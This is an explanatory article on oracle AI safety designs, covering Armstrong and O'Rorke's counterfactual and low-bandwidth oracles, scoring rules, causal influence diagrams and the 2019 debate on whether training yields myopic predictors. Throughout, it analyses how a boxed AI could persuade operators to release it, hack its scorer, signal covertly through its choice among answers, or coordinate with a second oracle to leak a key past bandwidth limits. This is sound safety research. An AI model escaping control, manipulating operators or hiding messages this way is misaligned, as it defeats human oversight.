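# Oracle AI designs and their return in predictive-model conditioning and Scientist AI

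## Background on oracles, predictors and agents

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. People decide what to do with the answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong. Most writers reserve the word for a hypothetical system that outperforms people in every field, but narrow oracles already exist. A pocket calculator, for example, answers arithmetic questions better than any person and does nothing else. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, call such systems domain-specific oracles and count computer algebra systems (programs that solve equations and integrals symbolically) as early examples.

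An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it prefers. An oracle can also be an agent. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) allows for an oracle that is a mere tool, with nothing like preferences, and for one that is a full agent whose builders let it act only by answering questions, as Katja Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 15*, her reading-group summary of the relevant chapter. The word "oracle" therefore describes the kind of output a system gives and leaves open whether the system has preferences.

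*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions available to the system. On this account, a person with locked-in syndrome has no affordances, however intelligent they are. Confining an AI to a text channel reduces its affordances but doesn't change its goals. Later proposals focus more on goals, and several start from a predictor, which is a system that estimates what someone would observe, or how likely a statement is to be true, given some stated information.

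### The case for an AI that only answers

An AI that runs factories, moves money or controls machinery has many ways to do harm, while an AI that can only print text seems to have very few. In the best-known study of this idea, *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute examined how people might use and control an oracle. Armstrong (2013) covered the same ground more briefly in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He grants that confinement is imperfect but thinks it is worth having. A good physical box closes every escape route except through the people who talk to the system.

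Armstrong also argues that building a safe oracle requires specifying fewer human values than building a safe autonomous AI. If libertarians, communists, Kantians and several religious groups each tried to build an autonomous AI they considered safe, each group would have to write most of its own values into the machine, and the machines would differ. Armstrong expects that the same groups would all want the same thing from a safe oracle, which is that it stay in its box and answer accurately. He roughly measures the difference using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Human values take a long program to describe, and a safe oracle can leave most of them out, so he rates a safe general AI as many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle.

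Armstrong rightly asks readers not to take that estimate too literally, because programmers still have to write some of the description that an oracle was supposed to spare them. To tell an oracle to stay in its box, they have to define what counts as the oracle, and Armstrong lists the candidates: the hardware, copies of its code, slightly altered copies, and other programs that behave the same way. Requiring accuracy also doesn't stop the system from choosing among accurate answers for the sake of their effects, which the builders surely don't want it to do. The argument still seems right in a weaker form. Rival groups could agree on more of the specification for an oracle than for an agent, even if the agreed part is hard to write down.

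Sarma and Hay report that some researchers also hoped an oracle would avoid the immediate need to solve the value alignment problem (how to give an AI goals that match human ones) and would then help people design safe agents. Bostrom compared oracles with "genies", systems that carry out a command and then wait for the next. According to Grace's summary, he remarks that anyone who plans to contain a genie tightly might do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead.

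### The case against, even with a perfect box

The central difficulty with oracles, as Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) describe it in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, is that even an AI in a perfect box can affect the world through its answers. No amount of engineering can remove this difficulty, because people consult an oracle in order to act on what they learn, and answers that had no influence would be useless. (The 2017 paper spells the second author's name O'Rourke, but the later papers that cite it use O'Rorke.)

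A sufficiently capable system might therefore talk its operators into giving it more control. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned, in a passage that Sarma and Hay quote, that even honest and altruistic operators would be vulnerable, since the system could appeal to their altruism. The evidence usually offered for this is thin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in text conversations with volunteers who stood to earn $10 if they kept him in, and Armstrong records that he got out in three attempts out of five. Five informal, low-stakes games are little guide to how often a careful institution would give way. But they show that a person of human intelligence can sometimes get out by argument alone, which makes a text-only channel look less safe than it first appears.

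Things could also go wrong without manipulation. Armstrong mentions that an economy might come to depend on its oracle so heavily that nobody dares switch it off, whatever it does.

He sorts the precautions into three groups. Capability control restricts what the system can do or output, for instance by allowing it to answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", or by resetting it after each run. Checks and balances are meant to catch bad behaviour early. For example, operators could ask questions they could solve themselves given enough time, then verify a random sample of the answers. If a thousand randomly chosen answers are all correct, the error rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3%. That would be good evidence that the oracle doesn't make frequent errors, but much weaker evidence that it won't give a single wrong answer to an important question.

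Motivational control tries to give the system motives that leave it with no wish to cause harm. Armstrong expected further work on this approach to yield the most, because he thought physical containment was already fairly well understood and doubted that checks could ever be reliable enough. He described the task as a kind of reverse ethics, in which the designers know roughly what behaviour they want and have to find the motives that would produce it. He and O'Rorke worked on that task in their 2017 paper.

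### Three worries that need different remedies

People who object to oracles often conflate three worries that have different causes. Bengio and colleagues mention all three within a few paragraphs of their summary.

One risk is that the system wants something, at least in the thin sense that it selects outputs for their effects, and steers its readers towards it. Armstrong and O'Rorke model the worst case, in which the oracle maximises reward, escape earns it the largest possible reward, and at least one of its available outputs would lead to escape. Any intelligent system in that position chooses that output. Yudkowsky argued that every oracle has goals of some sort, because finding good answers in a huge space of possible ones already requires optimisation (Grace reproduces the passage). Even if he is right, a goal about which line of thought to pursue is quite different from a goal about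 what the reader does next, and an oracle's safety depends largely on whether designers can keep the two separate.

Another worry is that a system can change the outcome it predicts, because people hear the prediction and respond to it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI whose election forecast influences the result. A prediction is self-fulfilling if making it causes it to become true or more likely. Predictions can also defeat themselves, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers down another road. These effects can occur even if the system has no goals, so proving that it has no preferences would not solve the problem.

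Finally, the system may be harmless until people build it into something that acts. Someone asks how to reach a goal, carries out the answer, feeds the result back in, and asks again. The loop pursues the goal, even though the part that answers questions does not. Bengio and colleagues concede that their design could be used this way and look partly to security measures and law to prevent it. Bostrom had noted more broadly that people might misuse an oracle that works as intended.

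These worries can conflict. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asked whether an oracle would think about the consequences of its answers, and whether it would care about them enough to warn the person asking. An oracle that ignores consequences has no motive to steer anyone or to volunteer a warning.

### How to reward an honest forecast

Several of the proposals rely on proper scoring rules, a method from statistics for rewarding forecasters. Under such a rule, an honest forecast earns the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome.

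Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. She reports a probability q, and her penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. Given her belief, she expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which simplifies to (q − 0.7)² + 0.21. The first term reaches its minimum of zero only at q = 0.7, so her best report is what she believes. The remaining 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the weather and doesn't depend on her report.

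The choice of rule matters. If the penalty were the absolute difference between her report and the outcome, her expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4q. This falls as q rises, so she would do best to report that rain was certain.

| Reported chance of rain | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

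Squared error belongs to a large family of scoring rules. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's general recipe, a forecaster who reports o for a quantity F is paid g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is any strictly convex, differentiable function. Her expected payment is the height, at her true expectation of F, of the tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so her expected payment is highest when she reports her true expectation. Setting g(o) = o² gives squared error with the sign reversed, plus F², which she cannot influence.

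The proviso that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome is important. Forecasting the weather doesn't change it, but suppose a confident forecast of some other event would make that event certain. The forecaster could then report a probability of 1 and receive no penalty, whereas honestly reporting a 70% chance that her forecast didn't affect would bring an average penalty of 0.21. The scoring rule meant to reward honesty would therefore also reward her for making the world easier to predict.

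A forecaster who cares about her total score over a year might also accept a slightly worse score today if that made later questions easier. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 lowers her expected score by only 0.01, so even a small later gain would make up for it. Under episodic scoring, which some authors call myopic, the system aims only to maximize the score for its present answer, so it has no reason to make this trade. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this crucial for one of their designs, because a series of individually harmless answers could be dangerous in combination. Erasing an oracle's memory between questions is not equivalent, since a system with no memory could still choose answers for their effect on the future. Episodic scoring does not prevent an answer from affecting events before it is scored.

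A scoring rule gets a forecaster to report what she believes, but it can't make the belief a good one. The usual standard for a good belief is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities one should hold after updating prior probabilities on the data. Suppose the forecaster starts at 50% for rain and then sees dark clouds, which in her experience precede 70% of wet days and 30% of dry ones. She multiplies each prior by the matching frequency, getting 0.35 for rain and 0.15 for no rain, then divides 0.35 by the total of 0.50 to get a posterior of 0.7 for rain. A different prior would have given her a different posterior from the same clouds, so a correct posterior can still be far from the truth when there is little data.

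Bengio and colleagues hope to train an AI towards probabilities of this kind. Their training objective has a single best solution, the correct conditional probabilities, and they expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it.

### From 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed two designs meant to stay safe even if the oracle would escape given the chance. The counterfactual oracle gets reward only when nobody reads its answer, and the low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list of answers judged safe in advance.

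In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues treated the language models that companies were already building as predictors. They asked how a user could get such a model to predict useful human work by choosing what it takes as already observed.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that generates theories to explain its data and estimates the probability that statements are true. They also want it to serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (June 2026) argues formally that a trained predictor of this sort would be accurate, and separately that it would be safe, with a bound on the risk.

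All four are meant to get useful answers from a system with no stake in what people do with them. It isn't obvious why work that began with imagined reward-maximisers in boxes resembles work on language models and Bayesian inference. Later researchers may have inherited the idea from Oxford or rediscovered it independently. The designs may also differ more than they seem to, and the resemblance may lie in the difficulties that arise for any question-answering machine once people act on its answers.

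## The counterfactual oracle, rewarded only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rorke start from their worst-case model, in which the oracle gets its highest reward from the answer that leads to its escape. Nobody knows how persuasive a future system will be or how careful its operators will be, so the model assumes the worst about both. A design that is safe with an oracle of unlimited skill should also be safe with weaker ones.

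One easy precaution is to switch the oracle off as soon as it answers, before anyone reads the answer. This removes its incentive to persuade readers, but also its incentive to be right, so its answers are useless. The counterfactual oracle keeps the early shutdown and adds a reward for accuracy.

### How an erasure works

Suppose someone asks the oracle for a company's share price in three months' time. The oracle produces a number. Usually it then shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and people read the number only afterwards. With some small probability, an erasure event happens instead, in which the number goes to an automated scorer and no human ever sees it. Despite the event's name, the scorer keeps a copy of the answer. Three months later, it looks up the price from a source that the designers chose in advance and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

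Write F for the quantity in question, o for the oracle's answer and E for the erasure event. Let I_E equal 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule.

People read an answer only when its reward is already fixed at zero, so an oracle would get no reward for persuading a reader to release it. The paper therefore drops the worst-case model's assumption that escape brings the highest reward. It still makes pessimistic assumptions about what the oracle can do, but now assumes that the designers set the oracle's goals. An oracle with freedom as a goal in itself would still send the escape message.

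### Why the oracle predicts a world without its answer

The proof is short. Take the general scoring rule from the discussion of honest forecasts, S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is strictly convex. The oracle earns something only if an erasure happens, so its expected reward for the answer o is

P(E) · [g(o) + (E(F | E, o) − o)g′(o)]

Here P(E) is the probability of an erasure, and E(F | E, o) is the expected value of F given that the oracle answered o and an erasure hid the answer. (The letter E denotes both the expected value and the erasure event.) If nobody reads the answer, it can't affect F, so E(F | E, o) is the same for every o and equals E(F | E).

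The expression in brackets is now the height of the tangent to g at o, measured at the fixed value E(F | E). As with the weather forecaster, that height is greatest when o equals E(F | E), so the oracle's best answer is the value it would expect if nobody read the answer.

The probability of an erasure multiplies the whole expression, so it does not affect which answer is best. Erasures can therefore be rare, and people can read nearly everything the oracle produces. But the oracle must have no influence over when erasures happen. Suppose the score is the negative of the squared error, so that a perfect answer earns zero and every other answer earns less. An unerased answer also earns zero, so an oracle that could prevent erasures could get the highest possible score whatever it answered.

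### An experiment with 26 companies

To illustrate the difference between read and unread answers, Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units, and its input identified the company.

If an erasure hid the forecast, company i made a profit of 26 − i, so profits ran from 25 down to 0. If the forecast became public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company made 70% of the profit it would have made with the forecast hidden, plus 60% of the profit the oracle had predicted.

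Take the company whose unread profit is 6. The trained oracle says 6, people read it, and the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The published forecast is too low by 1.8 because people believed it. There is also a forecast that would come true if published. It has to satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. The same rule gives these values for other companies:

| Unread profit, which the oracle reports | Actual profit once people read the report | Forecast that would come true if published |
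| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 19.5 | 26.25 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

The paper plots the network's mean squared error on erased and published forecasts against the number of erased episodes, the only ones from which the network learned. The error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but the error on published forecasts did not, because the network was predicting profits in a world where nobody had seen the forecast. Even once the network has learned to predict those profits perfectly, each published forecast is too low by 30% of the profit the company would have made had nobody read it. The mean squared error on published forecasts across the 26 companies is then about 19, and more training can't reduce it.

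Whether this error matters depends on why someone asked. An investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn gets the wrong number, and can correct it only if she knows how the market responds to forecasts. The oracle is more useful to people who want a warning, because they need to know what disaster would happen if nobody read the prediction, so that they can try to prevent it.

The experiment didn't include an oracle scored on its published answers, but the paper's own rule shows what such an oracle would aim for. With squared error as the penalty, its best answer for our company is 10.5, where the error is zero. With the formula S_g and g(o) = o², the reward is 2Fo − o². Substituting F = 4.2 + 0.6o gives 8.4o + 0.2o², which keeps growing as o grows, so the oracle would announce the largest profit it could. The two rules differ only by the term F², which matters only if the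 forecaster can affect F. When only the unread answers are scored, the oracle can't improve its score by changing F, so the difference no longer matters.

The experiment is a very weak test of safety, because a network that learns 26 numbers has no escape message to send and no model of its readers, so it couldn't have manipulated anyone under any reward. It does show that training on erased episodes produces forecasts of what would happen if nobody read them, as the formula implies, and that these forecasts can be quite inaccurate once people read them.

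### Which questions the oracle can answer

The safety argument places no limit on the length of an answer. Users can ask the oracle several questions in one episode and have the scorer add up the scores. If no erasure occurs, they can start another oracle on new questions as soon as the first has shut down.

They can also ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. The oracle then names an outcome x and a probability o, and the scorer applies S_g to whether x happened. For any outcome it names, the oracle maximizes its expected reward by setting o to the true probability of that outcome given an erasure, and its expected reward is then g(o). If g is increasing, the expected reward is highest for the most probable outcome. For example, if three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and g(o) = o², the expected rewards are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04.

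The choice of scoring rule also matters, because under plain squared error the oracle could get a perfect score for a useless answer by naming something impossible and giving it a probability of zero.

A tighter limit is that the scorer must be able to work out the right answer without help from anyone who has seen the oracle's output. Armstrong and O'Rorke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The question is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tries the treatment and the result reaches the scorer. If doctors would use the treatment only on the oracle's recommendation, there will be nothing to score in the erased cases, and the oracle will have no incentive to answer well when its answer is read. So users must be willing to run the test without knowing what the oracle advised.

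They must also resist putting the question to a second oracle when an erasure hides the first one's answer. The paper warns against this because the first oracle can predict that people will read the second one's answer, so its own best answer takes that into account.

In the profit example, suppose people always consult a second oracle after an erasure and give up if its answer is erased too, which happens 10% of the time. The second oracle is scored only when they give up, so it reports 6, the profit without a published forecast. Nine times in ten, people read this report and the company makes 7.8, and otherwise it makes 6, for an average of 7.62. The first oracle is scored in exactly these situations, so it reports 7.62. If people instead keep asking until they read an answer, no oracle is ever scored in a world without a published forecast, and the only report that all of them can give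 accurately is 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction that the erasures were supposed to remove.

### The missing arrow

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) diagrams the counterfactual oracle alongside other safety proposals, which makes it easier to see what the design relies on. The diagrams use different kinds of node for decisions, rewards and facts about the world, with arrows running from causes to effects.

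In ordinary supervised learning, a system learns from examples whose correct answers don't depend on its own, so the diagram has no arrow from the system's answer to the correct one. But a prediction can influence the correct answer if people act on it before that answer is known. Everitt and colleagues imagine a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction causes the company to go bankrupt, and the system receives full reward. The diagram for this case has an arrow from the system's answer to the state of the world, and another from the state of the world to the reward.

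Their version of the counterfactual oracle has two copies of the world, called a twin network. The oracle's answer affects the actual world, but its reward depends on how well the answer matches the counterfactual world, in which nobody read it. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), an earlier paper that Everitt co-wrote, a system can have an incentive to control some fact only if a path of arrows leads from that fact to its reward. No such path leads from the actual world in the twin network. The counterfactual world does affect the reward, but the answer has no effect on that world, so the oracle can't raise its reward by using its answer to change either one.

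All of this depends on the diagram having the right arrows. In a real machine, the scorer is a physical device, probably in the same building as the oracle. If an erased answer could affect the scorer in a way the designers hadn't thought of, the true diagram would contain an extra arrow and the incentive would return. The proof has the same gap, because it concerns the true value F, while the scorer can only base the reward on the recorded value.

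Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge a second assumption in their diagrams, that the system behaves as though it were maximizing the reward it had in training. They think this is often a good way to predict behaviour, but a diagram can't establish that training will produce such a system.

### The same design as a way of choosing training data

In September 2019, Wei Dai described the design more plainly in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, arguing that an erasure just means that the current episode has been selected for training. On this reading, the counterfactual oracle is an ordinary supervised learner with some extra rules. It keeps learning while people use it, it trains on a random selection of the questions, and its answer can't affect the correct answer before the scorer compares them.

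Dai credits much of this to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had described the same procedure, without mentioning oracles, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The usual way to build a supervised learner is to collect labelled examples, train on them and deploy the result. But the examples go out of date as the world changes, and the learner may have picked up patterns that held only in the training set. Christiano proposed labelling a random subset of cases throughout deployment, and choosing them after the learner has responded. A learner that can't predict which cases will be used for training can't behave well on those and differently on the rest.

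Christiano calls this a formal guarantee, which is true of averages, but it gives much less protection against rare failures. Suppose one answer in 100 goes to the scorer and one in 10,000 contains a dangerous message. On average, people will have read 99 dangerous messages before the scorer receives its first. Random checking therefore comes too late if a single such message is enough to release the oracle.

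Dai's reading allows a wider range of questions, because people may look at the question and work out the correct answer as long as they don't see the oracle's. A team of experts could write its own answer to a hard question, and a simple program could measure how far the oracle's answer was from theirs. The oracle would then be predicting what the experts would say, which may not be true but can cover many things that no database records.

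Training an oracle this way also has practical problems. If erasures happen 1% of the time, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes 100,000 questions. The paper's graph doesn't show this because its horizontal axis counts only erased episodes. Meanwhile, people would see 99% of the untrained oracle's early guesses. One of those guesses could in principle be an escape message, though random output seems unlikely to be persuasive. The sensible remedy is to hide every answer early in training and introduce random erasures once the oracle is competent. It also seems better to leave unerased episodes out of training, because treating their zero reward as feedback could teach the oracle that its good answers were no better than its bad ones.

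Armstrong and O'Rorke concluded that their two designs were "both safe and useful". Dai called that claim wrong or misleading, and listed problems that erasures don't solve. He didn't think these problems were specific to this design.

In two of them, someone else takes control of the score. A hostile government or another AI might one day control the data the scorer uses, and an oracle that foresaw this would predict whatever values the intruder was going to enter. Since people read most of the oracle's answers, the intruder could use them to send a message to the present by being likely to reward that message later. In Dai's stranger version, the oracle concludes that it probably lives in a simulation whose operators will eventually step in and change its training signal. In both cases the oracle is doing what the design requires, which is to predict what the scorer will record if nobody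 reads the answer.

He also worries that an oracle that can't predict a person exactly might predict someone who resembles a human being but has different values. The last item on his list, and the subject of most of the replies, is inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its designers trained it on.

### Whether training would produce such an oracle

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied to Dai's post that the scorer is a physical system and doesn't compare the answer with some ideal standard of correctness. He argued that relying on a scorer that is very hard to hack has the same weakness as putting an AI in a box, because the designers are still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt them. Dai answered that a scorer which keeps the output in memory and computes a simple distance would surely be much harder to attack than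 a human reader. That seems right, but while such a scorer makes an attack less likely, the AI still has a motive to attempt one.

Christiano thought Turner had misidentified the source of the problem. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, makes small changes to a network that would have improved its score on the examples it has seen, so in his view it wouldn't push a network towards hacking the scorer. He worried instead that training might happen to produce a network that pursues a high score by any available means. Such a network could tamper with its training in many other ways.

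Dai then compared two possible networks, one that optimizes for an answer close to the correct one and another that optimizes for a small recorded error. They behave identically in every episode where hacking doesn't occur, so scoring can't distinguish them. He soon noticed that even the first network might not be safe, because it could change the correct answer to match its own. The design needs a network that optimizes for accuracy while ignoring any effect it might have on the outcome, even one it can predict. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind about how much supervised training rules out.

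This is the most serious of the 2019 criticisms. The proof shows which answer earns the highest expected reward, but not what a trained system will try to do. This gap didn't matter in their experiment, because the network was too simple to have aims, but it matters more than anything else for the superintelligent oracle in their worst-case model.

The same gap affects the requirement that the oracle care only about the present episode. The designers can base the reward on a single episode, but they also need training to produce an oracle that cares only about that reward. An oracle that also cared about the rewards of its later copies could answer every question with the same escape message. Eventually someone would read an unerased answer, and the copies would benefit.

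In the comments on Dai's post, Ofer described a training method that would fail at this. After each episode, it leaves a successful network alone and scrambles an unsuccessful one. Over enough episodes, the method tends to settle on a network that arranges its own success in all future episodes, because any other kind eventually fails and gets scrambled. Dai pointed out that gradient descent instead adjusts the network to improve its score on a single episode, so it would push the network away from giving up accuracy now for an advantage later. Ofer came to agree, though he thought his argument might still apply to evolutionary methods, which copy the networks that last.

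Evan Hubinger, who later led the work on conditioning predictive models, was less reassured. He thought a network that optimizes for the future in general might be simpler than one that optimizes only up to the end of an episode, so training could produce the simpler one even if it never rewarded foresight. Dai doubted this because he expected a network to have some internal setting for how far ahead it optimizes, which training would gradually reduce. Christiano added that most common training methods are known to converge, at least roughly, on the best reward per episode.

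Christiano's point is about what the training method selects for, though, and Hubinger's is about the selected network's goals. Both could be right, since a network with long-term goals would score just as well as one with short-term goals if it detected no current opportunity to help its later copies. Nobody in the exchange had an experiment that could settle the question.

Another comment on Dai's post extended the warning about second oracles. Erasing one group's forecast doesn't help much if other groups run similar oracles and publish their forecasts. This is part of the wider problem of predictors influencing one another.

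### Erasing answers only in the oracle's model

All these versions require people to leave some answers unread. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a variant in which they can read every one. Its oracle uses two models of the world and builds the first from its record of past events. The second, called the planning world, is an altered copy in which the people using the oracle always see a blank screen. The oracle looks for the answer that would best predict events in the planning world, then displays it on the real screen.

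The aim is the same as in 2017, and the design should work for the same reason, which is that the displayed answer has no effect on the world that determines its quality. But the erasure happens only inside the model. Designers must therefore be able to edit the model the system plans with, which is a stronger requirement than controlling when it gets a reward. Holtman's claim is also more modest than the one in the original paper. He says the design is meant to give less manipulative answers than an oracle that predicts the real world would.

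The drawback is a harder learning problem. The oracle has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, but its records contain no blank screens. For the company with an unread profit of 6, a learner trained only on published forecasts could discover that profit equals 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast. If it then treated a blank screen as a forecast of zero, it would predict a profit of 4.2 instead of the correct 6.

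Holtman notes that the random erasures of 2017 solve this problem and can be seen as exploration, meaning actions a system takes to learn their effects. He also suggests a way to do without them, using the many recorded occasions on which people received the answer to an unrelated question. Such an answer gives them no more information about the present question than a blank screen would, so the oracle can use those occasions to estimate what people do when they have no information about it. The method works only if the other answers were uninformative, which is harder to ensure when people ask the oracle about closely connected things, such as the shares of two companies in the same industry. The warning about second oracles also applies to Holtman's version. If the people in the planning world respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle, the answer on the real screen will again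 depend on that oracle's answer.

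## The low-bandwidth oracle, limited to a short list of answers

The low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a list, L, of permitted answers, whereas the counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length. People read every answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens afterwards, so its safety comes from keeping unsafe answers off the list.

*Confirmed Selective Oracle* (Armstrong, 2016) introduced an early form of the design. The oracle names one of 1,000 stocks. A year later someone enters that stock's rank by growth, and the oracle's only goal is to make this number as small as possible. The designers don't need to define truth or accuracy, because the simplest way to get a low number is to pick a stock that does well.

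The oracle could also raise its reward by taking control of whatever enters the number, so Armstrong calls this goal very unsafe. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, which gains nothing from persuading its readers, this one would gain from any answer that led to its release. Armstrong therefore requires a physical box with no other channel out and a complete reset between questions. He also warns that if one item on the list would lead to the oracle's escape, the oracle will choose it.

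If an oracle is trying to escape, a long list of answers is much riskier than a short one. Suppose each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous in a way the reviewers missed. A system that picked at random would give a dangerous answer about once in 10,000 questions, whatever the length of the list. An oracle trying to escape would give one whenever the list contained one. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that the list contains a dangerous answer is 0.3% for 32 answers, 9.5% for 1,000 and almost 100% for a million.

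### Scoring an answer that people have read

Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, a version of the Oxford paper under his name alone, suggests two rewards for the stock question. If r(o) is the final rank of the chosen stock and |L| is the number of stocks on the list, the first is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

which gives 1 for the best stock and 0 for the worst. The second is 1/r(o), which puts much more weight on finding the very best.

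The two formulas can favour different answers. Suppose that, out of 1,000 stocks, one is sure to finish tenth, while another has a 20% chance of finishing first and otherwise finishes 500th. The first formula gives the safe stock 0.99 and the risky one an average of 0.60. The second gives the safe stock 0.10 and the risky one an average of about 0.20.

People can also score the outcome by their own judgement, without first defining what they are looking for. Armstrong expects a skilled oracle to work out what they will reward. The counterfactual oracle, with its automatic scorer, usually needs a more exact question.

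The reward must be episodic, since 20 answers from a list of 32 can together carry as much information as a single choice among 2^100 possibilities. If the oracle cares only slightly about later episodes, Armstrong proposes making it lose a lot of reward for each dishonest answer. The size of that loss depends on the reward formula. When the oracle is certain of the ranking, naming the second-best of 1,000 stocks lowers its reward by 0.001 under the first formula and 0.5 under the second. Armstrong also advises against questions with several almost equally good answers, since the oracle could use its choice among them as a signal while losing hardly any reward.

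### When reading the answer changes which answer is best

Because people read the answer before the outcome is known, the oracle chooses the answer that will score best once people have heard it. For some questions this is also the answer that would have scored best if the oracle had said nothing. Armstrong calls such questions top-answer-preserving. Write φ for the case in which the oracle gives no answer. The condition is that the same o is the best choice in both of these senses:

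o = argmax over o′ in L of E(R(o′) | φ)

o = argmax over o′ in L of E(R(o′) | o′)

Here "argmax" means the item with the highest value. The first line uses the reward each answer would get if nobody heard any of the answers, and the second uses the reward each would get after people heard it.

Asking which of three cities will get the most rain next month meets the condition, because the announcement doesn't affect the weather. Asking which of three banks will fail within a year may not. Suppose the oracle earns 1 if the bank it names fails and 0 otherwise, and the chances of failure are as follows:

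| Bank | If the oracle says nothing | If the oracle names this bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 40% |
| B | 3% | 90% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

Bank A is the most likely to fail if the oracle says nothing, but the oracle gets the most reward by naming Bank B, because B's customers would then rush to withdraw their money. Armstrong regards questions like this as the worst to ask, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

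He also suggests that the oracle's answer has little effect on the outcome when the top answer is preserved, but this doesn't follow from the definition. If naming bank A raised its chance of failure to 95%, A would be the top answer in both columns and the question would pass, even though the announcement would almost certainly ruin the bank. The condition guarantees that the oracle picks the same item it would have picked for a world where its answer isn't announced, but it doesn't limit how much the announcement changes that world.

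Armstrong tested the effect of announcements on a small neural network that saw 14 of 26 fictional companies and had to name the most profitable. Average profit fell by 1 from each company to the next. In one version the announcement had no effect, and in the other the named company gained 10 if its number was even and lost 10 if it was odd. In that second version, company 3 would average 20 if the oracle said nothing but 10 if named, and company 4 would average 19 if the oracle said nothing but 29 if named.

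The network named the right company more often when announcements had no effect, which Armstrong attributes to the rule being simpler to learn. The reaction to an announcement changes the top answer in about 32% of the possible lists of 14, nearly always because the lowest-numbered company has an odd number. The experiment therefore mixes questions where the top answer changes with questions where it stays the same. Like the counterfactual oracle experiment, it tests accuracy, not safety.

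### Funding a project beside a random one

Many useful questions don't have a numerical answer that can be looked up later. Suppose a funder has a list of 1,000 research projects and wants to know which is most likely to succeed. If she funds only the project the oracle recommends, she has nothing to compare it with. Armstrong proposes funding both the recommended project and another drawn at random from the rest. The oracle gets its reward if the funder later judges that its choice did better.

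If the funder would rank all 1,000 projects consistently, the project ranked r beats a random rival with probability (1,000 − r)/999. The best project always wins, and the 500th wins about half the time. This formula is the same as the first stock formula, so funding only two projects gives the oracle the same expected reward as funding and ranking all 1,000 would.

As with the first formula, the tenth-best project still wins 99.1% of the time, so the oracle has a strong incentive to avoid bad projects but only a slight one to choose the best over the tenth-best. The oracle is also predicting the funder's verdict, so it would favour a mediocre project with an impressive final report over a good project whose value took longer to show. The funder may also be biased if she knows which project the oracle chose.

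### Two safe answers can make an unsafe pair

Nobody knows how long a manipulative message has to be, so the list of answers may end up too short for the questions users want to ask. Using several oracles would allow more answers, but their combined output could exceed the limit set for each one. If that limit is 5 bits, each oracle can choose among 2^5 = 32 answers, and two oracles can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, or 10 bits. Reviewers who approved each oracle's 32 answers separately would not have reviewed those pairs.

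Armstrong makes the danger precise by replacing the manipulative message with a secret key that the oracle wants to pass to an eavesdropper. The key is 6 bits long, and the user, Alice, believes that any list of fewer than 32 answers is safe. She faces 100 doors, one hiding a prize and the rest hiding traps. A single oracle would need 100 possible answers, more than enough to identify one of 64 keys. So she asks one oracle for the first digit of the door's number and another for the second.

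Each oracle has only ten possible answers, which is enough to convey 3 bits, and together the two can pass on the whole key. Alice needs both digits to open a door, so neither oracle gets its reward until both have answered. They can coordinate without communicating because the first can predict that the second would complete the key if the first supplied half of it.

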